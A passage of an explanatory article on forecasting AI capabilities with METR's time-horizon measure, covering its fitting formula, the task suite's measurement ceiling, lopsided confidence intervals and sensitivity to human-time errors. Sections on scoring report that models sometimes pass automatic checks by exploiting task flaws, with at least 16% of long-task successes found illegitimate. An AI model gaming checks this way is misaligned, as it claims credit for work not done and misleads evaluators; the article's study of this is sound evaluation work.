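# Forecasting AI capabilities beyond the range that evaluations can measure

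## What the time horizon measures and where it stops

Forecasters usually predict AI capabilities by extending the trend in a measure of ability that researchers have tracked for several years. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete about half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The newest points on such a trend strongly affect a forecast, but they are often the worst measured because the best models already solve most of the hardest tasks in the test.

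Suppose that in May 2026 a forecaster wanted to estimate the chance that, by the end of the year, AI models would complete week-long software tasks (about 40 hours of work) at least half the time. To extend the trend, the forecaster needed to know the best models' current time horizon, but METR's test could not reliably distinguish a horizon of 24 hours of work from one of 72. If the true horizon was 72 hours, the models had already passed 40 hours. If it was 24, they needed about three quarters of a doubling to get there, which would take some 14 weeks at the 131-day doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives for the period since 2023.

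METR has since raised the limit by adding far longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks about a work week long. But the same difficulty returns whenever models catch up with the longest tasks in the test, as METR's previous suite illustrates.

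### How METR makes a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Attempts of two and eight hours therefore give a human time of four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

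Failed attempts do not count towards the human time. In the two sets of longer tasks behind the original paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa and colleagues had no human attempts to use for 21 of the 169 tasks, so they used researchers' estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the later steps of the analysis nonetheless treat each human time as exactly known.

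The models then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps, and launches six independent runs per task. According to METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers then look for runs in which a model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and check that the model had a large enough budget of text. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

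For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the chance that the model completes it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. The values of β and h come from the fit, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. More generally, a time horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve crosses a stated success rate, called the reliability level, which is 50% unless another figure is given.

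The logarithm treats equal multiples of human time as equal steps, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that this assumption fails in places. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

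### What the number does not mean

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complex. The most common mistake is to think the time horizon is how long a model can work on its own, when it is based on how long tasks take humans. According to METR, models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

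The time horizon also does not measure the share of jobs a model can do. A model with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's day of work, because of how METR chooses its tasks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer can follow and results that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. Being new to a project makes a large difference by itself. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work, and Kwa reports that those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

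According to METR, a model's 50% success rate at its time horizon comes partly from tasks it consistently completes or fails, and partly from tasks where its results vary between attempts. For example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

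To count as long, a task has to be a single piece of work. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its idea of a task that takes many hours is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite and its ceiling

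METR estimates time horizons from a fixed set of tasks called a task suite. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster.

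Only 31 tasks in the suite, about one in seven, are eight hours or longer. None is over 30 hours, so the suite has no task as long as a work week. METR has measured how long people take on 5 of the 31 tasks, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

A test needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to place the model on the scale, since the curve crosses 50% somewhere between them. By early 2026, tasks that models failed were becoming scarce. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as already nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

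The formula shows why time horizons of 24 and 72 hours are so hard to tell apart with such a suite. If a model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon, a typical ratio in the original paper, then a model with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours should succeed on 72% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks and 45% of its attempts at 30-hour tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of 72 hours should succeed on 87% and 68%. Across 31 long tasks, this threefold difference in time horizon is equivalent to solving five to seven more tasks. A few tasks that happen to suit one model, or a few wrong guesses about human times, could produce a gap of that size.

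On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite's measurement ceiling is therefore 16 hours of human time. This is well below the length of the longest task because a few tasks near 30 hours are not enough to determine the position of the curve. The fitting procedure will still return a number above 16 hours if a model does well enough. A forecaster can take such a number as a sign that the model is strong, but should allow for how little data supports it before using it as the starting point of a trend.

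Adding more long tasks to the suite would extend the measure, but perhaps not indefinitely. Kwa notes that all the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Because no task involves repeated exchanges between the model and a person, it is unclear whether a model with a three-year time horizon would be like a worker who needs the normal amount of feedback from a manager or one who needs none. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, a model that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and time horizons beyond that point would no longer usefully separate models. Cotra thinks that dividing projects up this way probably will not fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

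### Three meanings of "90%"

Discussions of the high end often cite a "90th percentile" or a "90%" figure, which can refer to three different quantities. A forecaster's 90th percentile is the value that the forecaster gives a future outcome a 10% chance of exceeding. A confidence interval is the range of time horizons that are plausible for one existing model given its test results. METR calculates it by randomly resampling tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. A model's 90% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the curve predicts a 90% success rate.

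| Quantity | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast percentile | Where the best models will stand at a future date | In January 2026 Cotra put the 80th percentile for the end of the year at about 40 hours; a 90th percentile would be higher |
| Upper end of a confidence interval | How high one model's time horizon could plausibly be, given its results | The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ended at 66 hours |
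| Time horizon at 90% reliability | The length of task that a model completes nine times in ten | A model with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours might have a 90% time horizon of 47 minutes |

The interval describes uncertainty about a model already measured, while a forecast for December also has to allow for models that no one has yet released. The two are easy to confuse because both give a large number of hours for the top end. Longer tasks in the suite could lower the interval's upper end of 66 hours without any change in the model. Cotra's revised guess in March, that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, was above the upper end of the interval for the best model then measured. The percentages do not match either, because the upper end of a 95% interval corresponds to the 97.5th percentile.

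Requiring higher reliability shortens the time horizon. On the same assumed curve as before, the ten-hour model has a time horizon of two hours at 80% reliability, 47 minutes at 90% (the figure in the table), and about three minutes at 99%. The data cannot support the 99% figure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and the estimated 99% time horizon of every model would be zero.

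### How the high end goes unrecorded

Forecasters tend to get incomplete results for models whose time horizons are above the ceiling. An evaluator may publish a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", instead of an estimate. Time horizons of 17 hours and 170 hours would both fit that bound.

On its page, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warns readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, so a missing entry is not evidence that a model did badly. But a trend line drawn through the remaining points omits these models.

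Charts can also hide high estimates. If the vertical axis stops at 16 hours, any higher estimate either disappears or sits on the upper edge, and a row of points along that edge makes progress look as if it is levelling off.

Surveys and forecasting questions lose information when their top answer category is open-ended. If that category is "more than a day", a respondent who expects 25 hours and one who expects 1,000 give the same answer, and no later analysis of the answers can separate them. Unless the question defines "a day", some respondents will also read it as eight hours of work and others as 24 hours.

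## Telling a measurement from a lower bound

A reported time horizon of 12 hours may be supported by good evidence both above and below that value, or the evidence may show little more than that the horizon is probably at least five hours. Both cases look the same as points on a chart. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how the fitted curve converts successes and failures into hours, and why the upper end of an estimate becomes uncertain well before the lower end does.

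### Why the fit needs failures

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Fithian writes METR's curve in these terms:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time of a task, α reflects the model's general ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time tasks double in length. This is the logistic curve from the previous section with its terms rearranged. At a 50% success rate the odds are one to one and the log-odds are zero, so α equals β × log₂(t), and therefore:

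50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

With t in hours, an α of 2.4 and a β of 0.6 give a time horizon of 2⁴, or 16 hours. The curve predicts 65% success on eight-hour tasks and 35% on 32-hour tasks. The examples below keep the slope of 0.6, which is close to the slope in the previous section's examples.

The fitting procedure finds the values of α and β that make the model's actual results most probable. Successes on long tasks raise the estimated time horizon, and failures lower it. With a fixed slope, the best fit is the time horizon at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. If a model solves five tasks out of five, the predicted number must also be five, which requires a 100% chance of success on every task, and therefore an infinite time horizon. These results make a short time horizon unlikely but set no upper limit on it.

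In practice, even strong models fail a few short tasks. Those failures keep the estimate finite, but they are weak evidence about where success drops to 50%. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) warns that the right-hand end of the curve is not meaningfully constrained, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

When models outgrow an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together just below the achievable maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a much higher score is impossible without cheating. Time horizons have no maximum, so when models outgrow METR's suite, the estimates can keep climbing while the intervals around them widen. A reader who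 looks only at the estimates may see accelerating progress.

### Three tasks out of five

If a model solves three of five tasks that each take people about 16 hours, its observed success rate is 60%, which on its own would imply a time horizon of about 26 hours. But with only five tasks, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 15% to 95%. A model with a true rate of 15% would solve three or more of the five only about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 95% would solve three or fewer about as rarely.

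Dividing the log-odds of these rates by the slope gives the number of doublings above or below 16 hours. A 15% success rate has log-odds of about −1.8, which is 2.9 doublings below 16 hours, or about 2 hours. A 95% success rate has log-odds of about 2.9, which is 4.8 doublings above 16 hours, or about 450 hours. The five tasks alone are therefore consistent with anything from a quarter of a working day to eleven working weeks.

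| Tasks solved | 95% interval for the success rate | Time horizons this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | 34 minutes to 120 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 2 to 450 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% | 5.5 to 7,000 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 14.5 hours upwards, with no limit |

Going from three successes to four multiplies the lower end of the estimated range by less than three and the upper end by about 16. The curve flattens as success approaches 100%, so small differences in the success rate correspond to very large differences in the time horizon. On 16-hour tasks, a success rate of 50% implies a time horizon of 16 hours, and 55% implies 20. A rate of 90% implies about 200 hours and 95% about 480, but a handful of tasks is too few to tell those two rates apart.

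A very weak model has the opposite problem. It fails almost every task, so the lower end of its estimate is uncertain. The best models don't have this problem because they solve plenty of the shorter tasks in METR's suite.

### What the shorter tasks add

Suppose the same model also solves 17 of 20 tasks that take about two hours. If the slope is 0.6, the 25 results give a time horizon of about 18 hours, with an interval from 5 to 80 hours. The upper end of the interval is much lower than before because a model with a 450-hour time horizon should succeed on 99% of two-hour tasks, and this one failed three of the 20.

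The improvement depends on the slope. The two-hour tasks alone show only that the model solves about 85% of tasks of that length. Getting a time horizon from that result requires extending the curve down to 50%, and the slope determines how far to extend it. The horizon is 15 hours with a slope of 0.6, 40 hours with a slope of 0.4, and less than 8 hours with a slope of 0.9. METR estimates each model's slope from the same results, so a few long tasks have to help determine both the position of the curve and its steepness.

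The calculation also assumes that the log-odds keep falling in a straight line as tasks get longer. Fithian sees no reason in advance why newly built tasks beyond the current range should follow that line, and thinks their difficulty could rise unusually slowly or quickly.

A third assumption is that long tasks differ from short ones mainly in length. In METR's suite, length is partly tied to subject. According to Kwa and colleagues, the tasks from RE-Bench, one of the suite's three sources, are all machine learning research and all count as eight hours long. If a model is unusually good at that kind of work, it will appear able to handle eight-hour tasks in general. METR accordingly regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates.

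### How METR calculates its intervals

The exact interval in the example treats every result as independent, but METR's results are correlated. The suite's tasks belong to about 80 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks, so a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. Repeated attempts at a single task also tend to have the same outcome. Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Six attempts at each of five long tasks therefore provide much less information than 30 independent results.

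METR calculates confidence intervals for its time horizons by resampling its results in stages, a method called a hierarchical bootstrap. It first draws task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. Each draw is random and with replacement, so some items appear several times and others drop out. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons as the interval.

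METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The five-task example shows why the intervals are lopsided. Each new sample consists of five draws from three solved tasks and two failed ones. The chance of drawing only solved tasks is (3/5)⁵, or about 8%, and the fit to those samples gives no finite time horizon. The chance of drawing only failed tasks is (2/5)⁵, or about 1%. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the samples at each end, which removes all the samples without a success but not all those without a failure. The interval therefore runs from about three hours to infinity. In the full suite, failures on other tasks usually keep the estimate finite, but the intervals are still lopsided. The fewer long tasks a model fails, the more often a sample omits most of those failures,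 which makes the estimated time horizon very long.

The interval describes how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR explains that in 2.5% of random draws, the tasks would happen to be hard enough for the code to return less than 1 hour 49 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

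Resampling cannot reveal problems that every sample shares. For example, it treats the human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in them widens the intervals by 14%. It also cannot show how a model would do on a 60-hour task, because the suite has none.

### Three models near the ceiling

Kwa puts METR's usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, so the upper end of an interval is about four times the lower end. The margins grew as models approached the longest tasks.

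| Model and suite | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6 |

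When METR published its first time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it distrusted the upper end of the interval, which it attributed to a shortage of long tasks. It did not expect further work to show a time horizon above 20 hours. In January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. The estimate for the same, unchanged model rose by 11%, while the upper end of its interval fell from about 20 hours to 12, so METR had been right to distrust the earlier upper end.

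The improvement lasted only until METR added the next strong model, Opus 4.6, in February. In March, METR lowered its estimate for the model to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure. The interval ran from 5.3 hours to five and a half times the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate, which Becker recalled as 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

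The overlap between the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 does not imply that the two models might be equally capable, because both attempted the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all models together, so the errors are highly correlated. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the individual figures, though Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The size of the jump to Opus 4.6 was also in doubt. Lee concluded that no one could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

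The May result for Mythos Preview is the easiest to misread. Its estimate is higher than that of Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower, at 55 hours instead of 66. Taken literally, the intervals would make a 60-hour time horizon plausible for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. The narrower interval doesn't mean METR measured Mythos Preview better. An interval can narrow without any new long tasks, for example because the fitted curve is steeper. With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the interval in the three-of-five example is 4 to 150 hours instead of 2 to 450. METR's notice that its suite is unreliable above 16 hours is a better guide here than the 55-hour upper end.

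### The dispute over the chart

In April 2026, online critics complained that METR's intervals were too wide to be useful and that its chart hid the problem. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, but the chart's vertical axis stopped too low to show the top of it. On the chart's logarithmic scale, the part of the interval above the estimate is about twice as long as the part below. At a doubling time of 131 days, that upper part equals more than ten months of progress. The critics asked whether Opus 4.6 might be a year ahead of METR's trend, and readers could not see from the chart that the data left this open.

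They also argued that the test failed to separate obviously different models. The intervals for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially. They also objected that the suite's 228 tasks made the evidence look more extensive than it was. Opus 4.6 had a 94% success rate on tasks between about 16 minutes and an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information.

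A METR staff member replied that the intervals were large but would not call them "egregious", as the critics had. They said most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, so the differences between models were generally significant. They thought the real remedy was probably to present the uncertainty better, and accepted that the suite could not accurately measure the time horizon of Opus 4.6. METR was working on longer tasks, which are hard to make for reasons besides money. Other staff had already urged caution. David Rein of METR, as quoted by Lee, had written, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

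The reply addresses the complaint about overlapping intervals but not the one about the chart. Errors that two models share largely cancel out when someone compares the models, but not when someone asks whether a model can do 40-hour tasks, which is the kind of question a forecaster usually has. METR had not hidden the numbers, since Lee found the interval for Opus 4.6 by hovering over its point. A forecaster should take the interval from those figures, not from the length of the line on the chart.

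### Checks before using a published figure

The most direct check is to look for failures among the longest tasks. Readers can do this on METR's page of current figures, which plots every task for a chosen model and colours it by success rate. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 never solved five of the 19 long software tasks. Those failures give some evidence, though not much, for an upper limit on its time horizon, which was estimated at 12 hours. If a model has solved every task in the top band, its reported time horizon is a lower bound, even if the publisher gives a single number.

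The width of the interval provides a second check. In METR's estimates, the upper end is normally about four times the lower end, and a ratio above ten suggests that few results limit the estimate from above. It also helps to see which side of the estimate is wider. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. This check works only below the measurement ceiling. Above it, the ratio can mislead, as with Mythos Preview, which would seem better measured than Opus 4.6 by the ratio alone.

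If a figure comes with "at least", or with a notice like METR's, a forecaster should record those words along with the number. Entering Mythos Preview as exactly 16 hours would treat a lower bound as a measurement and could make progress look slower than it was. But 16 hours is not a guaranteed minimum, because the 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours. "At least 16 hours" is best read as describing where the estimate falls, and anyone who needs a cautious minimum should use 8.5 hours.

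## Checking how far the estimate depends on analysis choices

METR's confidence intervals do not reflect errors that every resample shares, such as errors in the type of curve, the human times or the scoring. To find such errors, an analyst has to change one part of the analysis, refit the curve and see how far the estimate moves.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much time-horizon estimates depend on modelling assumptions. Most of the tests use Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest estimated time horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its estimate also depends most on the assumptions, because it failed so few of the suite's longest tasks.

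### The shape of the curve

The mistake METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting procedure. Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to stop a fit from reacting too strongly to a few results, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only among the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at an even longer task length. The penalty therefore made strong models' time horizons too long and weak models' too short. Because the newest models are the strongest, it also made growth look slightly too fast. The correction cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

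Curves can come out too shallow even without a penalty. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even the best models sometimes fail them. The fitting procedure scores each curve by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the model's results, so a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts three times as heavily as one where it predicted 90%. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, including the part that determines the time horizon.

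Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled to over two hours. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a model's 80% time horizon can also fall when it does better on tasks it solves only 20% of the time. Both effects occur because only two numbers describe the curve, so changing the results at one end moves the other end too.

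Barry then fitted eleven alternatives. One gave all models the same slope, another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and others, such as a rolling average of success rates, assumed no fixed formula. For recent models in METR's data, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%.

Barry tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. Using one slope for all models gave the lowest error on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information, so a shared slope is a sensible default for refitting the data. With a shared slope, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours.

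Estimates at 80% reliability are less settled than those at 50%. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long because the method ignores how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A model that can do a typical one-hour task 80% of the time will succeed less often on randomly chosen one-hour tasks, because some are unusually hard. Barry's alternatives raise the 80% figure instead. A tenfold error equals about 14 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time, so a forecast about 80% reliability needs a much wider range than one about 50%.

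Barry also checked whether the results depended on the 15% of tasks that are public, since a developer could have trained a model on them. Leaving these out usually changed the 50% time horizon by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks that are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does particularly well on this kind of work in general. Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, which the published interval already allows for.

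### Random errors in the human times

The interval treats the human times as exact, but they are least reliable for the longest tasks. Drew Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid human timing for 29% of the suite, including about a fifth of the tasks under eight hours and 26 of the 31 longer ones.

Barry measured the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing early estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most of the long tasks have no times to average.

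Overestimates and underestimates of task length do not cancel out at the top of the suite, even if they are equally common. Suppose that 12 tasks really take eight hours, six take 16, and none takes longer. Each recorded time is equally likely to be half the true length, correct, or double. On average, eight tasks will have a recorded time of 16 hours or more: four eight-hour tasks with doubled times, two 16-hour tasks with correct times, and two 16-hour tasks with doubled times. Six of these eight recorded times are too high and none is too low. The geometric mean of the recorded times is 19 hours, while that of the true times is 11. If a model solves half of these tasks, its time horizon will look much longer than it is. A weaker model's 50% point is in the middle of the suite, where some tasks are overestimated and others underestimated, so the errors distort its estimate less.

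Random errors also weaken the observed relationship between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. For a model near the top of the suite, the flatter curve moves the 50% point to a longer length, as the penalty did.

Barry could not remove the errors from METR's data, but could add more and measure the effect. Using a method called SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"), Barry made 200 altered copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to each copy, and then extended the relationship between noise and time horizon back to a point with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted relationship implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain would raise the time horizon by about 57% on average. Removing the existing noise therefore means dividing the 12-hour estimate by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%.

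The uncertainty is large. In individual simulations, the added noise raised the time horizon by between 0% and 150%. Reversing those changes would reduce it by between 0% and 60%. Barry could not rule out any reduction in that range for the best models, with about 30% as a rough central figure. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a log-normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. Barry thought this fitted reasonably well, but Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who refitted METR's human timings, found that large errors are more common than a log-normal distribution implies.

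Barry used a cruder test to bound the error that a few badly inflated human times could cause. The test lowered every human time above eight hours to exactly eight. Recent models' 50% time horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours.

These reductions overlap, so adding them together would overstate their combined effect. Before the noise correction, the shared-slope curve gave a much lower figure than METR's standard curve, but the correction lowered the shared-slope figure by only 6%. After the correction, the estimates for Opus 4.6 from four curves range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowers the range to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, which is close to the lower end of METR's published interval.

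Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of the human times, would raise the estimate. Someone who gives up on a task after ten hours would have needed longer than that, and the people who finished were probably faster. ErnestScribbler calculated that including failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. If this correction and Barry's could be multiplied, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would be about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published figure. Barry did not test the effect of failed attempts, so the lower estimates from most of Barry's tests are weak evidence that the true figure is lower.

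### Successes that should not count

Scores can also be wrong because a model can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR had already revised or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR 2026).

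The effect on a time horizon depends on how the analyst treats these runs. Suppose that a model passes the check in 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and that 16% of those passes are illegitimate. With the slope of 0.6 from the previous section, the tasks would imply these time horizons:

| Treatment of illegitimate runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 26 hours |
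| Leave them out | 56% | 21 hours |
| Count them as failures | 50% | 16 hours |

Counting passes where the model took a shortcut as successes gives it credit for work it did not do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have managed the task properly. The gap between the two estimates grows as success rates rise. If the model passed the check 90% of the time, counting the same share of passes as failures would cut its time horizon from about 200 hours to about 60.

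A forecaster should find out whether the evaluator reviewed the successful runs on long tasks and how it treated those that used a shortcut. If the evaluator publishes results for individual runs, the forecaster can refit the curve under each treatment to see how much the estimate changes. The 16% is a minimum, because reviewers can miss shortcuts.

### Which errors cancel in the trend

Most of these errors affect the level of a time horizon more than the rate at which time horizons grow. ErnestScribbler tested this by estimating how uncertainty in the human times affects both. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error shared by all the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

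The doubling time hardly reacts to such an error because the curve depends only on the ratio of the model's time horizon to the task's human time. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, the fit returns a time horizon 2.3 times too long for every model. In logarithms, the error adds the same amount to every point:

log₂(2.3 × h) = log₂(2.3) + log₂(h)

The trend line moves up by 1.2 doublings, and its slope stays the same. Models with time horizons of one hour and eight hours would appear to have horizons of 2.3 and 18.4 hours, which are still three doublings apart.

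The error still affects forecast dates. At 131 days per doubling, 1.2 doublings take about five months, so a model might reach a 40-hour time horizon five months earlier or later than the trend suggests. For a forecast one year ahead, this error matters more than the uncertainty in the doubling time. A doubling time of 131 days implies growth of about 6.9 times in a year, and changing the doubling time by 10% in either direction changes that growth to between 5.8 and 8.6 times.

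The cancellation fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, but lacked the data to test this and asked METR for it. Suppose that METR's testers on one-hour tasks were typical professionals, while those on 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as typical professionals. A task recorded as 16 hours would then take a typical professional 32 hours. Progress from a one-hour to a 16-hour time horizon would look like four doublings when it was actually five. If that progress took 524 days, the measured doubling time would be 131 days and the true one 105 days.

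Random noise also affects the trend, because it inflates only the newest estimates. In Barry's tests, correcting for it made little difference to any model before Opus 4.5. The effect on the doubling time is larger over shorter periods. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and a line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of about 142 days. Cutting the Opus 4.6 estimate by 36% raises that to 155 days. But if time horizons had been doubling every 131 days for one year, the same cut to the last point would raise that year's doubling time to about 171 days. Estimates of a recent speed-up are therefore much more sensitive to analysis choices than estimates of the long-run trend.

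Changing the definition of a time horizon can change the trend far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the human testers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period. Human success, like AI success, falls as tasks get longer, and when the two curves are close to parallel, a small rise in one moves their crossing point a long way. The 1.9-month doubling time is valid under that definition, but it cannot be combined with a starting point from METR's chart.

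### When equal multiples are unequal steps

To test whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's curve with a flexible function, f:

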